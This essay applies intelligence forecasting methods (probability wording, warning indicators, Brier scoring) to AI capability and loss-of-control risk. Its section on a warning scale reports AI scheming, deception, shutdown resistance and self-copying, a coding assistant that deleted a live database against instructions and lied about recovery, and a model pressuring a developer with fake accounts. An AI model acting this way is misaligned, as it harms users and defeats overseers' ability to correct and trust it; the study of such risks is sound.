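The usual objection to numbers is that they make a guess look like a measurement. Several analysts in the DIA's trial warned that percentages could suggest a precision that neither the data nor an analyst's hunch justified. The UK government prefers words for much the same reason, since most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data.

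The last digits of analysts' probabilities can carry information, so rounding them off can make forecasts less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the effect of rounding on 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They replaced each numerical forecast with a coarser one that matched common verbal expressions, including those that intelligence agencies recommend. The coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate.

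For example, if an event has a 22% chance and a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 32.5%, the middle of the American band, the expected squared error (the basis of the Brier score) rises from 0.172 to 0.183, or about 6%. The loss is modest, but an analyst can avoid it by adding a number.

Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that coarse scales discard the most information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. Some of the most important questions about AI concern unlikely disasters. On the American scale, a 1% chance and a 5% chance are both "remote", although one is five times the other, and the scale has no band below 1%. Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026 is even harder to interpret, because one reader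 could take "low" to mean one in 20 and another one in 10,000.

Tournament forecasters answer questions with clear outcomes and find out how they did, and many intelligence analysts do neither. The result therefore shows that people can make meaningful distinctions finer than seven bands, but not that every analyst can. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when they estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the less accurate.

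The fear of false precision is thus partly justified when analysts are untrained, but vague words are a poor remedy because they leave the analyst just as uncertain and also leave the reader unsure what the analyst meant. It is better to round the number sensibly and show how much it depends on assumptions. Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to words rather than replacing the words. A Canadian intelligence unit did so from 2004 to 2011, writing, for example, that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that its staff resisted at first but became used to the numbers, and that its director reported that analysts paid closer attention to their judgements.

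### "Not years, it is months"

Intelligence agencies have made a prominent public statement about AI capabilities that had the same fault as the 1951 estimate. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence) published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). *The AI shift in cyber risk* said that frontier models were "anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would transform both attack and defence, and then added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

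News organisations disagreed about what was months away. CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months* (2026) reported that it was AI models whose attacks could overwhelm government and business defences, but the agencies had not written that. Stanciuc (2026), in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*, took the timeframe to refer to the public release of such models. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that AI could outsmart prevailing cybersecurity knowledge within months. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the agencies behind the statement, drew a milder conclusion. Its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) applies "months, not years" to how quickly assumptions about cyber risk go out of date, a point the joint statement also makes near its end.

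The statement gives no odds for any of these events. "Months" could mean two or 18, and nobody can check whether models have exceeded "current industry expectations" without knowing whose expectations the agencies meant. "Anticipated" does not show who expects this. Kent similarly complained that analysts used "it appears" or "it seems" to avoid responsibility for a judgement.

The agencies were urging executives to act, not writing an intelligence estimate. Their advice, such as installing security updates faster and limiting access to important systems, makes sense at almost any odds. The vagueness matters more to someone deciding whether to replace an expensive old system this year or in three years. The vagueness may also have helped the six agencies agree, as "serious possibility" helped Kent's colleagues agree on a sentence when the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

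A version that readers could check would state each possible meaning separately and let the agencies fill in the probabilities. The tests and date below are illustrations. The date is one year after the statement, about the longest period that "months, not years" naturally covers.

1. There is a __% chance that, by 22 June 2027, the UK AI Security Institute will report that an AI model took control of a simulated company network without human help, in at least five of ten attempts, while human staff defended it.
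2. There is a __% chance that, by the same date, anyone will be able to download a model that achieves this.
3. There is a __% chance that, by the same date, at least one of the six agencies will publicly blame an attack run mainly by AI for shutting down an essential service, such as a hospital, for more than a day.

A separate sentence after each judgement would give the agencies' confidence in it and their reasons. The probabilities of the judgements might differ widely, because a model could pass the first test while its developer kept it private, and attackers who had such a model might still fail against real organisations, whose defenders also use AI. An executive who read the original sentence could not tell which of these outcomes the agencies expected.

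### Wording the invented example

In the invented example, the analyst calculated a 68% probability that the developer's model had a general capability, based on the outside test alone. That is "likely" on the American scale. After the third customer reported that the model needed two corrections, the probability fell to 48%, which is a "roughly even chance" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

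An official may take "roughly even chance" to mean that the analyst has learned nothing. The same calculation supports a more definite judgement, however. It gave a 24% probability to hidden human help, so there is a 76% chance that the developer's staff did not secretly do part of the work. The analyst reports both:

> There is a 48% chance (roughly even) that the model can complete a wide range of month-long software projects without human help. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 26% to 61%. There is a 76% chance (likely) that the developer's employees did not secretly help the model in the outside test. We have low confidence in these judgements because they depend mainly on one test of ten projects, which ran on the developer's own servers. We lowered the capability estimate from 68% to 48% because a customer had to correct the model twice. A new test of ten projects on the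 evaluator's own computers would raise it to about 84% if the model finished at least six, and lower it to about 24% if it did not.

The last sentence shows the official what low confidence means in practice. The analyst sees a 40% chance that the model will finish at least six projects, and the figures for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average to the present figure (0.4 × 84 + 0.6 × 24 = 48). An official who can wait for the test may prefer to, since either result would be much more informative than the current estimate.

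The numbers also show the official how much the analyst and the two colleagues who challenged the estimate disagree. One colleague argued for 61%, which is "likely", and the other for 39%, which is "unlikely". The three estimates are at most 22 points apart, but the words alone would make the analysts seem to contradict one another.

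## Indicators and warning thresholds

An estimate describes what analysts believe on the day they write it. An official who reads that there is a 48% chance a model can complete month-long projects also needs to know which later events should change that figure, and when to act. Intelligence agencies deal with this through indications and warning, a method in which analysts decide in advance what to look for and what to do if it appears. It has six steps:

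1. Describe the feared event precisely enough that two people would agree whether it had happened.
2. Work back to what must happen first.
3. Turn each earlier step into an indicator, something an observer could see.
4. Give someone the job of watching for each indicator.
5. Set a threshold, the amount of evidence that counts as an alarm.
6. Attach a response to each threshold, so that nobody has to invent one in a crisis.

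An indicator is something to watch for, while an indication is evidence that it has happened. An American list of indicators from the early 1960s included "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels". A Soviet bomber's flight over the aircraft carrier *Constellation* was an indication of this.

### Cold War watch lists

The United States had an advanced system for monitoring signs of war by the early days of the Korean War, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*. Canada's intelligence committee wanted one too, but settled for regular papers on how close war seemed. Patton described the American system in *The Monitoring of War Indicators* in 1959, after working on it for some years. A Watch Committee of senior officers from the main agencies met every week, or every day in a crisis, and a centre with a staff of 25 prepared its evidence. The committee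 sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after its members were called to meet.

The analysts listed what the Soviet Union would have to do before it could start a war and sorted them into four stages, from building up particular forces over years to positioning them for an attack. The early actions were consistent with ordinary caution, but the later ones were so urgent and expensive that a government would probably take them only if it had decided to fight. Patton's colleagues also planned separate lists for different observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, could notice on their way to work that some underground stations were closed or that fire engines were missing from their usual places.

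Patton acknowledged that indicator lists often went out of date quickly and that his colleagues had not yet produced a satisfactory one for missiles. He also said the method worked poorly in a local crisis, when an army might have completed its preparations before its leaders had decided whether to attack. Similarly, tests can show that an AI model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but not whether anyone will use it for one.

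A few years later, Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tested how well analysts agreed about what indicators meant. The American list had grown to 123 indicators. Five experienced people rated 28 of them from −2 to +2 on how strongly each supported or weakened seven explanations, such as a surprise attack, a limited war or a diplomatic crisis. They agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on others. Their written reasons showed that some of the disagreements came from different readings of terms in the explanations, and much of the difference disappeared once everyone used the same definitions.

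In a further analysis of eight indicators, limited war and guerrilla war had very similar ratings, so an analyst could not have used those eight to tell which of the two was coming. The ratings were opinions that nobody compared with real wars, so the experiment shows that vague definitions cause disagreement, but not that the indicators worked.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening in a given quarter, and an indicator fires 80% of the time when the event is coming and 10% of the time when it is not. About 70% of the indicator's alarms will be false.

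Suppose an event is coming in 5% of quarters, and an indicator fires in 80% of those quarters and 10% of the others. Over 1,000 quarters, it would fire in 40 of the 50 when the event is coming and in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so the chance of the event after an alarm is about 30%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.296. If the indicator stays silent, the chance falls to about 1%.

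A second indicator with the same error rates helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If both fire, the chance of the event rises to 77%. If only the first fires, the chance falls to about 9%. But if the second indicator only repeats information from the first one's source, the chance stays at 30%.

With two independent indicators, the official also has to choose a rule for when to act.

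| Rule | Real events caught | Quarters with a false alarm when nothing is coming | Chance of the event after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the first fires | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Act if either fires | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Act only if both fire | 64% | 1% | 77% |

No rule is best for every purpose. Acting is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of the event multiplied by the damage that acting would prevent. If the probability is 30%, an official should be willing to spend up to 30% of the damage prevented, which would justify many precautions even though seven alarms in ten are false. It makes sense to take an inexpensive step after the first alarm, such as ordering another test, and to save expensive measures until both alarms have fired. Patton described warnings that rose in a similar way, from what might be only unease, to a judgment that war could be near if certain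 further steps followed, to a prediction that an attack was coming.

People get tired of false alarms, a problem Grabo calls the "cry-wolf syndrome" in *Warning Intelligence*. The first indicator would fire about once every two years, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that its first three alarms would all be false. An official who had ordered three unnecessary responses might well ignore the fourth alarm, and even an accurate indicator is useless if nobody acts on it. Israel partly mobilised in spring 1973 against an Egyptian attack that did not come, which made another expensive mobilisation harder to justify that October, when the attack was real.

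An alarm can also seem false because the response worked. India postponed a nuclear test after the United States protested in 1995, so someone counting alarms and tests would record that warning as false.

Patton worried that officers who did nothing but look for signs of war would raise too many false alarms, since they tended to become "enthusiasts, if not zealots". He thought that joint review by several agencies prevented this and had reduced the number of scares, but he gave no figures. He also doubted proposals to have a computer turn indications into a "temperature" reading of the danger, because both the information and the weights given to it would be so uncertain.

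### A warning scale for loss of control

The most direct attempt to apply the method to AI comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose watching for the point at which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. They name seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to comply;
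- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces good results in training but the wrong ones elsewhere;
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

A scale from 0 to 5 then combines the indications into a single warning level. The table shortens the criteria.

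| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Several research findings about the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents in real use; two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
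| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections fail and harm occurs on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world had reached in February 2026, but they write that all seven indicators had already appeared, some of them in real use. By their own criteria, that rules out levels 0 and 1. Their evidence is uneven. They link none of their eleven groups of findings to the indicator for unauthorised acquisition of resources, although one group includes models that copied themselves to another server. Later in the year, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests, and these fit that indicator better.

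The levels are hard to tell apart in practice. In a 2025 case described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find that it showed three indicators, involved concealment and caused harm, which together meet three of the four main criteria for level 4. This one incident could put the world at level 2 or level 4, depending on whether a level requires all its criteria or only one. The scale leaves this unclear because it joins many of the criteria with "and/or".

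It can also be hard to classify an incident as research or real use. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer during a test, but the developer was a real person outside the test, so an analyst could defend either classification. The institute could repeat Ramsey and Boerner's exercise to find out how serious these problems are. Several people would separately assign levels to the same 20 incidents, and the institute would rewrite the criteria wherever they disagreed.

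The scale also doesn't come with false-alarm rates. If all seven indicators have appeared and people still control their AI systems, the mere appearance of one can't be strong evidence that loss of control is near. Changes in how often the behaviour occurs, or how serious it is, would be more informative, but measuring them requires counting the tests as well as the incidents. The paper also leaves specific responses to later publications, so the sixth step is missing for now.

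A more basic limit of the framework for tracking capabilities is that its indicators mostly measure behaviour. An extremely capable model that behaved well would leave the scale at 0, while a weak model can set off an indicator. One of the framework's examples is a simple game-playing program that learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of collecting the coin. An official needs information about both capability and behaviour, since a deceptive model is far more dangerous if it is also very capable.

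### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to revise any plan that assumes advanced AI is far away if AI systems show they can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 policy meeting in Washington preferred similar signposts, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, to academic benchmarks. The report gives no numerical thresholds for these signposts.

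Whether AI met RAND's first trigger in 2026 depends on how we interpret the trigger. According to METR's November measurements, the best models had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a person about one working week. If the trend holds, they will reach two weeks by about March 2027. But METR had already reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks. So AI systems have shown that they can do some multi-week projects when the goal is clear and success is easy to check, but not that they can do most multi-week projects, or do them reliably.

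The second trigger is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure a share of research. It could mean lines of code, experiments, working hours or decisions, and AI's share of the code is probably much larger than its share of the decisions. The best public evidence concerns speed. Using METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. If AI did part of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a speed-up of 1.7 would mean AI had taken over 1 − 1/1.7, or about 41%, of the work. AI does not work instantly, and experiments still wait for computers, so the true share would have to be higher to produce the same speed-up. This calculation is crude, but it suggests a leading company could already be near or past the halfway mark.

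In response, RAND suggests only reconsidering long-range assumptions. This takes little effort, so governments should do it now instead of waiting for settled definitions.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their importance when a system crosses them. This is a good reason to keep drastic measures out of an automatic plan, but a weaker reason to leave out modest ones, such as a meeting within a week, because a government that commits to nothing can keep postponing the discussion.

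RAND also lists five areas to monitor: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing power, and capabilities that affect national security. Its description of where each stood in early 2026 went out of date as quickly as Patton's lists did. RAND placed models well below experts on very hard mathematics, but by November AI was solving problems that mathematicians had left open for decades.

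### Developers' own thresholds

Several AI companies have published "if-then" commitments, which name a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will add if a model reaches it. Their thresholds for automating AI research differ considerably. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, one test for the highest level was whether AI had cut the time needed for a generation of improvement to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months running. The threshold in Anthropic's mid-2025 policy was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, it was AI that could substantially speed up progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate.

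The companies revise these documents often, but under the 2025 versions the same finding would have counted differently at each company. In October 2026 METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in the recent past. A similar finding at Google would have come close to the example Google gives, depending on the starting period. At OpenAI, it would have been far below the threshold of a fivefold speed-up. It would not have shown whether Anthropic's own threshold had been met, because a company that is advancing faster may still need its junior researchers.

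*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even with internal evidence, METR could say only that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The company that decides whether a model has crossed a threshold usually also has to respond with delays and extra safeguards, so it has a reason to wait for more proof.

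Governments also need their own responses. Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented cloud computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need. In a small pilot, they rated 13 things a government might need to be able to do. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. Only one or two team members made each rating, so the numbers are illustrative. But governments can use the exercise to find missing responses before any alarm, without having to predict when it will come.

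### The dispute over perplexity

A single measure that every company used would remove some of these differences. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The figures it published are the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

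loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for all n tokens. Better predictions give a lower loss.

OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, but says he does not know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree on a limit they will not cross until they can better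 understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that companies would need to have safeguards before each increase in capability.

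Developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, so it could give an early warning. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would not account for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's data on 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that want a limit in that range have little time to agree on it.

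Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −77 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second divides it into 110, their losses are 0.77 and 0.70, and the second seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

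Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models in Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from later training, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

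A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to make its model look weaker, whereas companies are usually tempted to exaggerate. The company could choose a test text that is harder to predict, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference later.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in the outcome. A simple comparison of loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than OpenAI's, and OpenAI would benefit if the industry adopted a scale it has used for years. But whatever the companies' motives, the example of GPT-4o and o1 shows that capability can rise a great deal without a change in perplexity to signal it. Pachocki partly allows for this, since he wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity would work best as an early alarm, alongside tests of the finished model by outsiders. Kaplan suggests placing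 outside evaluators inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay names anyone who would check the figures.

### Indicators for the invented example

The official in the invented example wants to know when to act on the developer's claim. The analyst first defines the event: by 30 June 2027, at least one model can, without human help, complete at least half of a varied set of month-long software projects that its developer did not choose. The analyst then draws up a short list of indicators.

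| Indicator | Who watches | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's model succeeds on the evaluator's own computers | The outside evaluator | Six of ten new projects | Raise the estimate to about 84% and brief senior officials |
| Customers stop having to correct the model | The analyst, using records that customers agree to keep | No corrections in 10 of 20 month-long projects | Revise the estimate and plan for wide use |
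| A rival's model passes the same test | The outside evaluator | Six of ten new projects | Plan for several companies to have the capability |
| An open-weight model passes the same test | The outside evaluator | Six of ten new projects | Adopt safeguards that still work when nobody can withdraw the model |
| The developer stops checking the model's work | The analyst, through interviews with staff | Two teams confirm it | Ask for another test, but leave the estimate alone |

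The analyst can work out the first indicator's error rates from the earlier estimates. The model would pass 70% of the time if it had a general capability and about 12% of the time if it did not. This indicator is slightly less reliable than the alarm in the calculation above, which left the chance of the event at only 30%. A pass would still raise the probability of a general capability to 84%, because the analyst starts from 48% instead of 5%.

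The first, third and fourth indicators rely on the same evaluator and the same kind of project. If the engineers have overestimated how long people would need for these projects, all three could give false alarms at once. The customers' records come from real jobs with their own budgets and deadlines, so they would make a better second alarm than another pass on the evaluator's test.

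## Scoring estimates against outcomes

An official can learn what an analyst believes from a carefully worded estimate, but to learn whether the analyst tends to be right, someone has to record the analyst's probabilities and compare them with what happened. Intelligence agencies seldom do this, though it is routine in weather forecasting. Researchers have nevertheless scored several thousand of the agencies' forecasts.

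### The Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the events that the analyst gives a 70% chance will happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects both. For a single forecast it is

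(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

The analyst in the invented example gave the developer's claim a 48% chance. If the claim proves true, the score is (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27, and if it proves false, the score is 0.48² = 0.23. An estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way. A colleague who said 95% on a hunch would get a nearly perfect score, close to zero, if the claim proved true, so a single score is very weak evidence of an analyst's skill.

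A longer record is more informative. Suppose four analysts give probabilities for the same 20 AI developments, and ten of them happen. Each analyst's average score is then

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals the share that happened times the share that did not, which is 0.25 here. To calculate the other two terms, we group the forecasts that gave the same probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between the share of events that happened in each group and the share that happened overall. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened.

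| Analyst | Probabilities given | Events that happened | Discrimination | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for all 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% for ten, 30% for ten | 9 of the first ten, 1 of the others | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| C | 90% for ten, 10% for ten | 9 of the first ten, 1 of the others | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| D | 90% for ten, 10% for ten | 6 of the first ten, 4 of the others | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

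Analyst A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help distinguish one development from another. B can tell which developments are coming but is underconfident, so a reader could improve B's forecasts by treating 70% as 90% and 30% as 10%. D's forecasts are exactly as confident as C's, but D would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

Twenty forecasts are enough to show that D is poorly calibrated. If D's probabilities had been right, a record this bad would occur about once in 2,400 attempts. The evidence that B is underconfident is weaker, because even if B's probabilities had been right, there would be about a 4% chance that this many events or more would go the way B leaned. These figures assume that the events are independent. One strong new model can settle several questions about AI at once, so a longer record is needed to judge an AI forecaster.

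### Canadian intelligence forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had put a number beside each forecast in the internal versions of their reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged what had happened.

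The analysts rated the actual outcome as more likely than not in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall frequency. Discrimination lowered the score by 0.182 from that baseline, and calibration error raised it by only 0.016 (0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074). Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

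The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts are cautious by professional habit because they have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials. American training may also encourage underconfidence. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, the training warns analysts about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence.

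Making the Canadian analysts' probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 25% to 10%, reduced the typical gap between those probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it. The correction also changed 10% to zero, which would be dangerous if an official concluded that no precautions were necessary.

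Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, questioned how hard the forecasts in the Canadian study were. More than half had a score of 0 or 0.01, and 96% concerned the following year. A weather forecaster can earn a better score in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than an equally skilled one in St. Louis. The study included difficulty ratings, but the raters made them afterwards, when knowing the outcome may have made a question look easier than it was.

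Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* again reports good accuracy and underconfidence, and finds no support for the idea that the good scores were mainly due to easy topics. The two studies are good evidence that experienced analysts can forecast events in their own region some months ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

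### What the best tournament forecasters did differently

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA sponsored a tournament in which five university teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project won, and *Forecasting Tournaments* attributes its victory to its training, its use of teams and prediction markets, its groups of top forecasters, and the formulas it used to combine forecasts.

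*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's experiments in the first two years, which covered 199 questions. The researchers randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of participants, the original superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

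The table shows average second-year scores for forecasts made in the first and last weeks that a question was open. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so the scores in the table are half of those they reported.

| Group | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.08 |
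| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Superforecasters' forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those that untrained people working alone made in the last week, although questions stayed open for more than three months on average. Superforecasters also did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had just been lucky. But the project put all of them into elite teams, so the experiment cannot show how much working in those teams improved their accuracy.

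The benefits of training and ordinary teams are less certain. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the data and found that these effects shrank, disappeared or reversed once it allowed for other differences between participants. For an agency that wants better AI forecasts, the evidence is therefore stronger for keeping scores and finding its best forecasters than for giving everyone a short training course.

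The formulas gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined probability away from 50%. The second step makes sense when people know different things. If five people each give an event a 70% chance for a separate reason, someone who knew all five reasons would give it more than 70%.

### Comparisons with analysts who had secrets

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the research consultancy Arb examined the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The figure comes from comparing the Good Judgment Project's best formula with a prediction market for American intelligence analysts. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability.

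The best formula combined forecasts from a much wider group than the superforecasters. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several other formulas did almost as well. The project's own prediction market was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its forecasters' estimates was notably worse. The comparison is therefore better evidence about ways of combining forecasts than about the value of secret information. Analysts could also trade on subjects outside their speciality, so their market may not have reflected expert opinion.

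Secrets probably matter more in forecasting an unreleased AI model than in forecasting a foreign election, which newspapers cover. A skilled forecaster with only public information cannot know a test result the developer has kept private.

### Analysis reports and a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018) also used a market of this kind to score ordinary intelligence reports. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, they posted 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded American reports as questions on the analysts' market. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and inferred the probabilities. The inferred probabilities differed from the outcomes by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 30 for the market's probabilities.

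The market had newer information, because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after each report appeared. But the market's advantage was smaller when the delay was longer, which suggests that newer information was not the main reason for that advantage.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found a more serious problem. The five readers had also made their own forecasts before reading the reports, and these were about as accurate as the market's, with an average Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.188. Their inferences from the reports scored 0.252 and correlated strongly with their own opinions. The original study may therefore have measured the readers' beliefs, and their difficulty in interpreting the reports, as much as the reports' accuracy. Traders could also choose their questions and when to forecast, while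 analysts who write reports are usually assigned their topics and deadlines.

It is still unclear whether the market was more accurate than the reports, but the study showed how vague the reports were. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, the readers' inferences differed by at least 50 percentage points. No scoring rule can measure a report's accuracy if experienced readers disagree this much about what it predicted.

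The inferred probabilities also erred differently from the Canadians' forecasts. Of the 24 events with an inferred probability of around 70%, only eight happened. Applying the Canadian correction to these forecasts would have made them worse.

### Why agencies seldom keep score

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy. American agencies rate their reports, but mainly on form. ODNI raters score eight of the nine tradecraft standards from "poor" to "excellent". For the accuracy standard, they record only whether a judgement is unclear, conditional or unconditional, so a clear prediction gets the same mark whether or not it comes true. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) reports that many people in the agencies resist scientific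 measurement of accuracy and prefer critical reviews.

There are some good reasons for not scoring estimates against outcomes, most of which Smith gave in 1969. He had once tried to calculate a "batting average" for National Intelligence Estimates and found it impossible. He reckoned that almost 20 years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them so easy that getting 95% right would not have been impressive. Many others depended on conditions that were never met. Some were partly right, and he asked how many missiles beyond a predicted 500 would make an estimate wrong.

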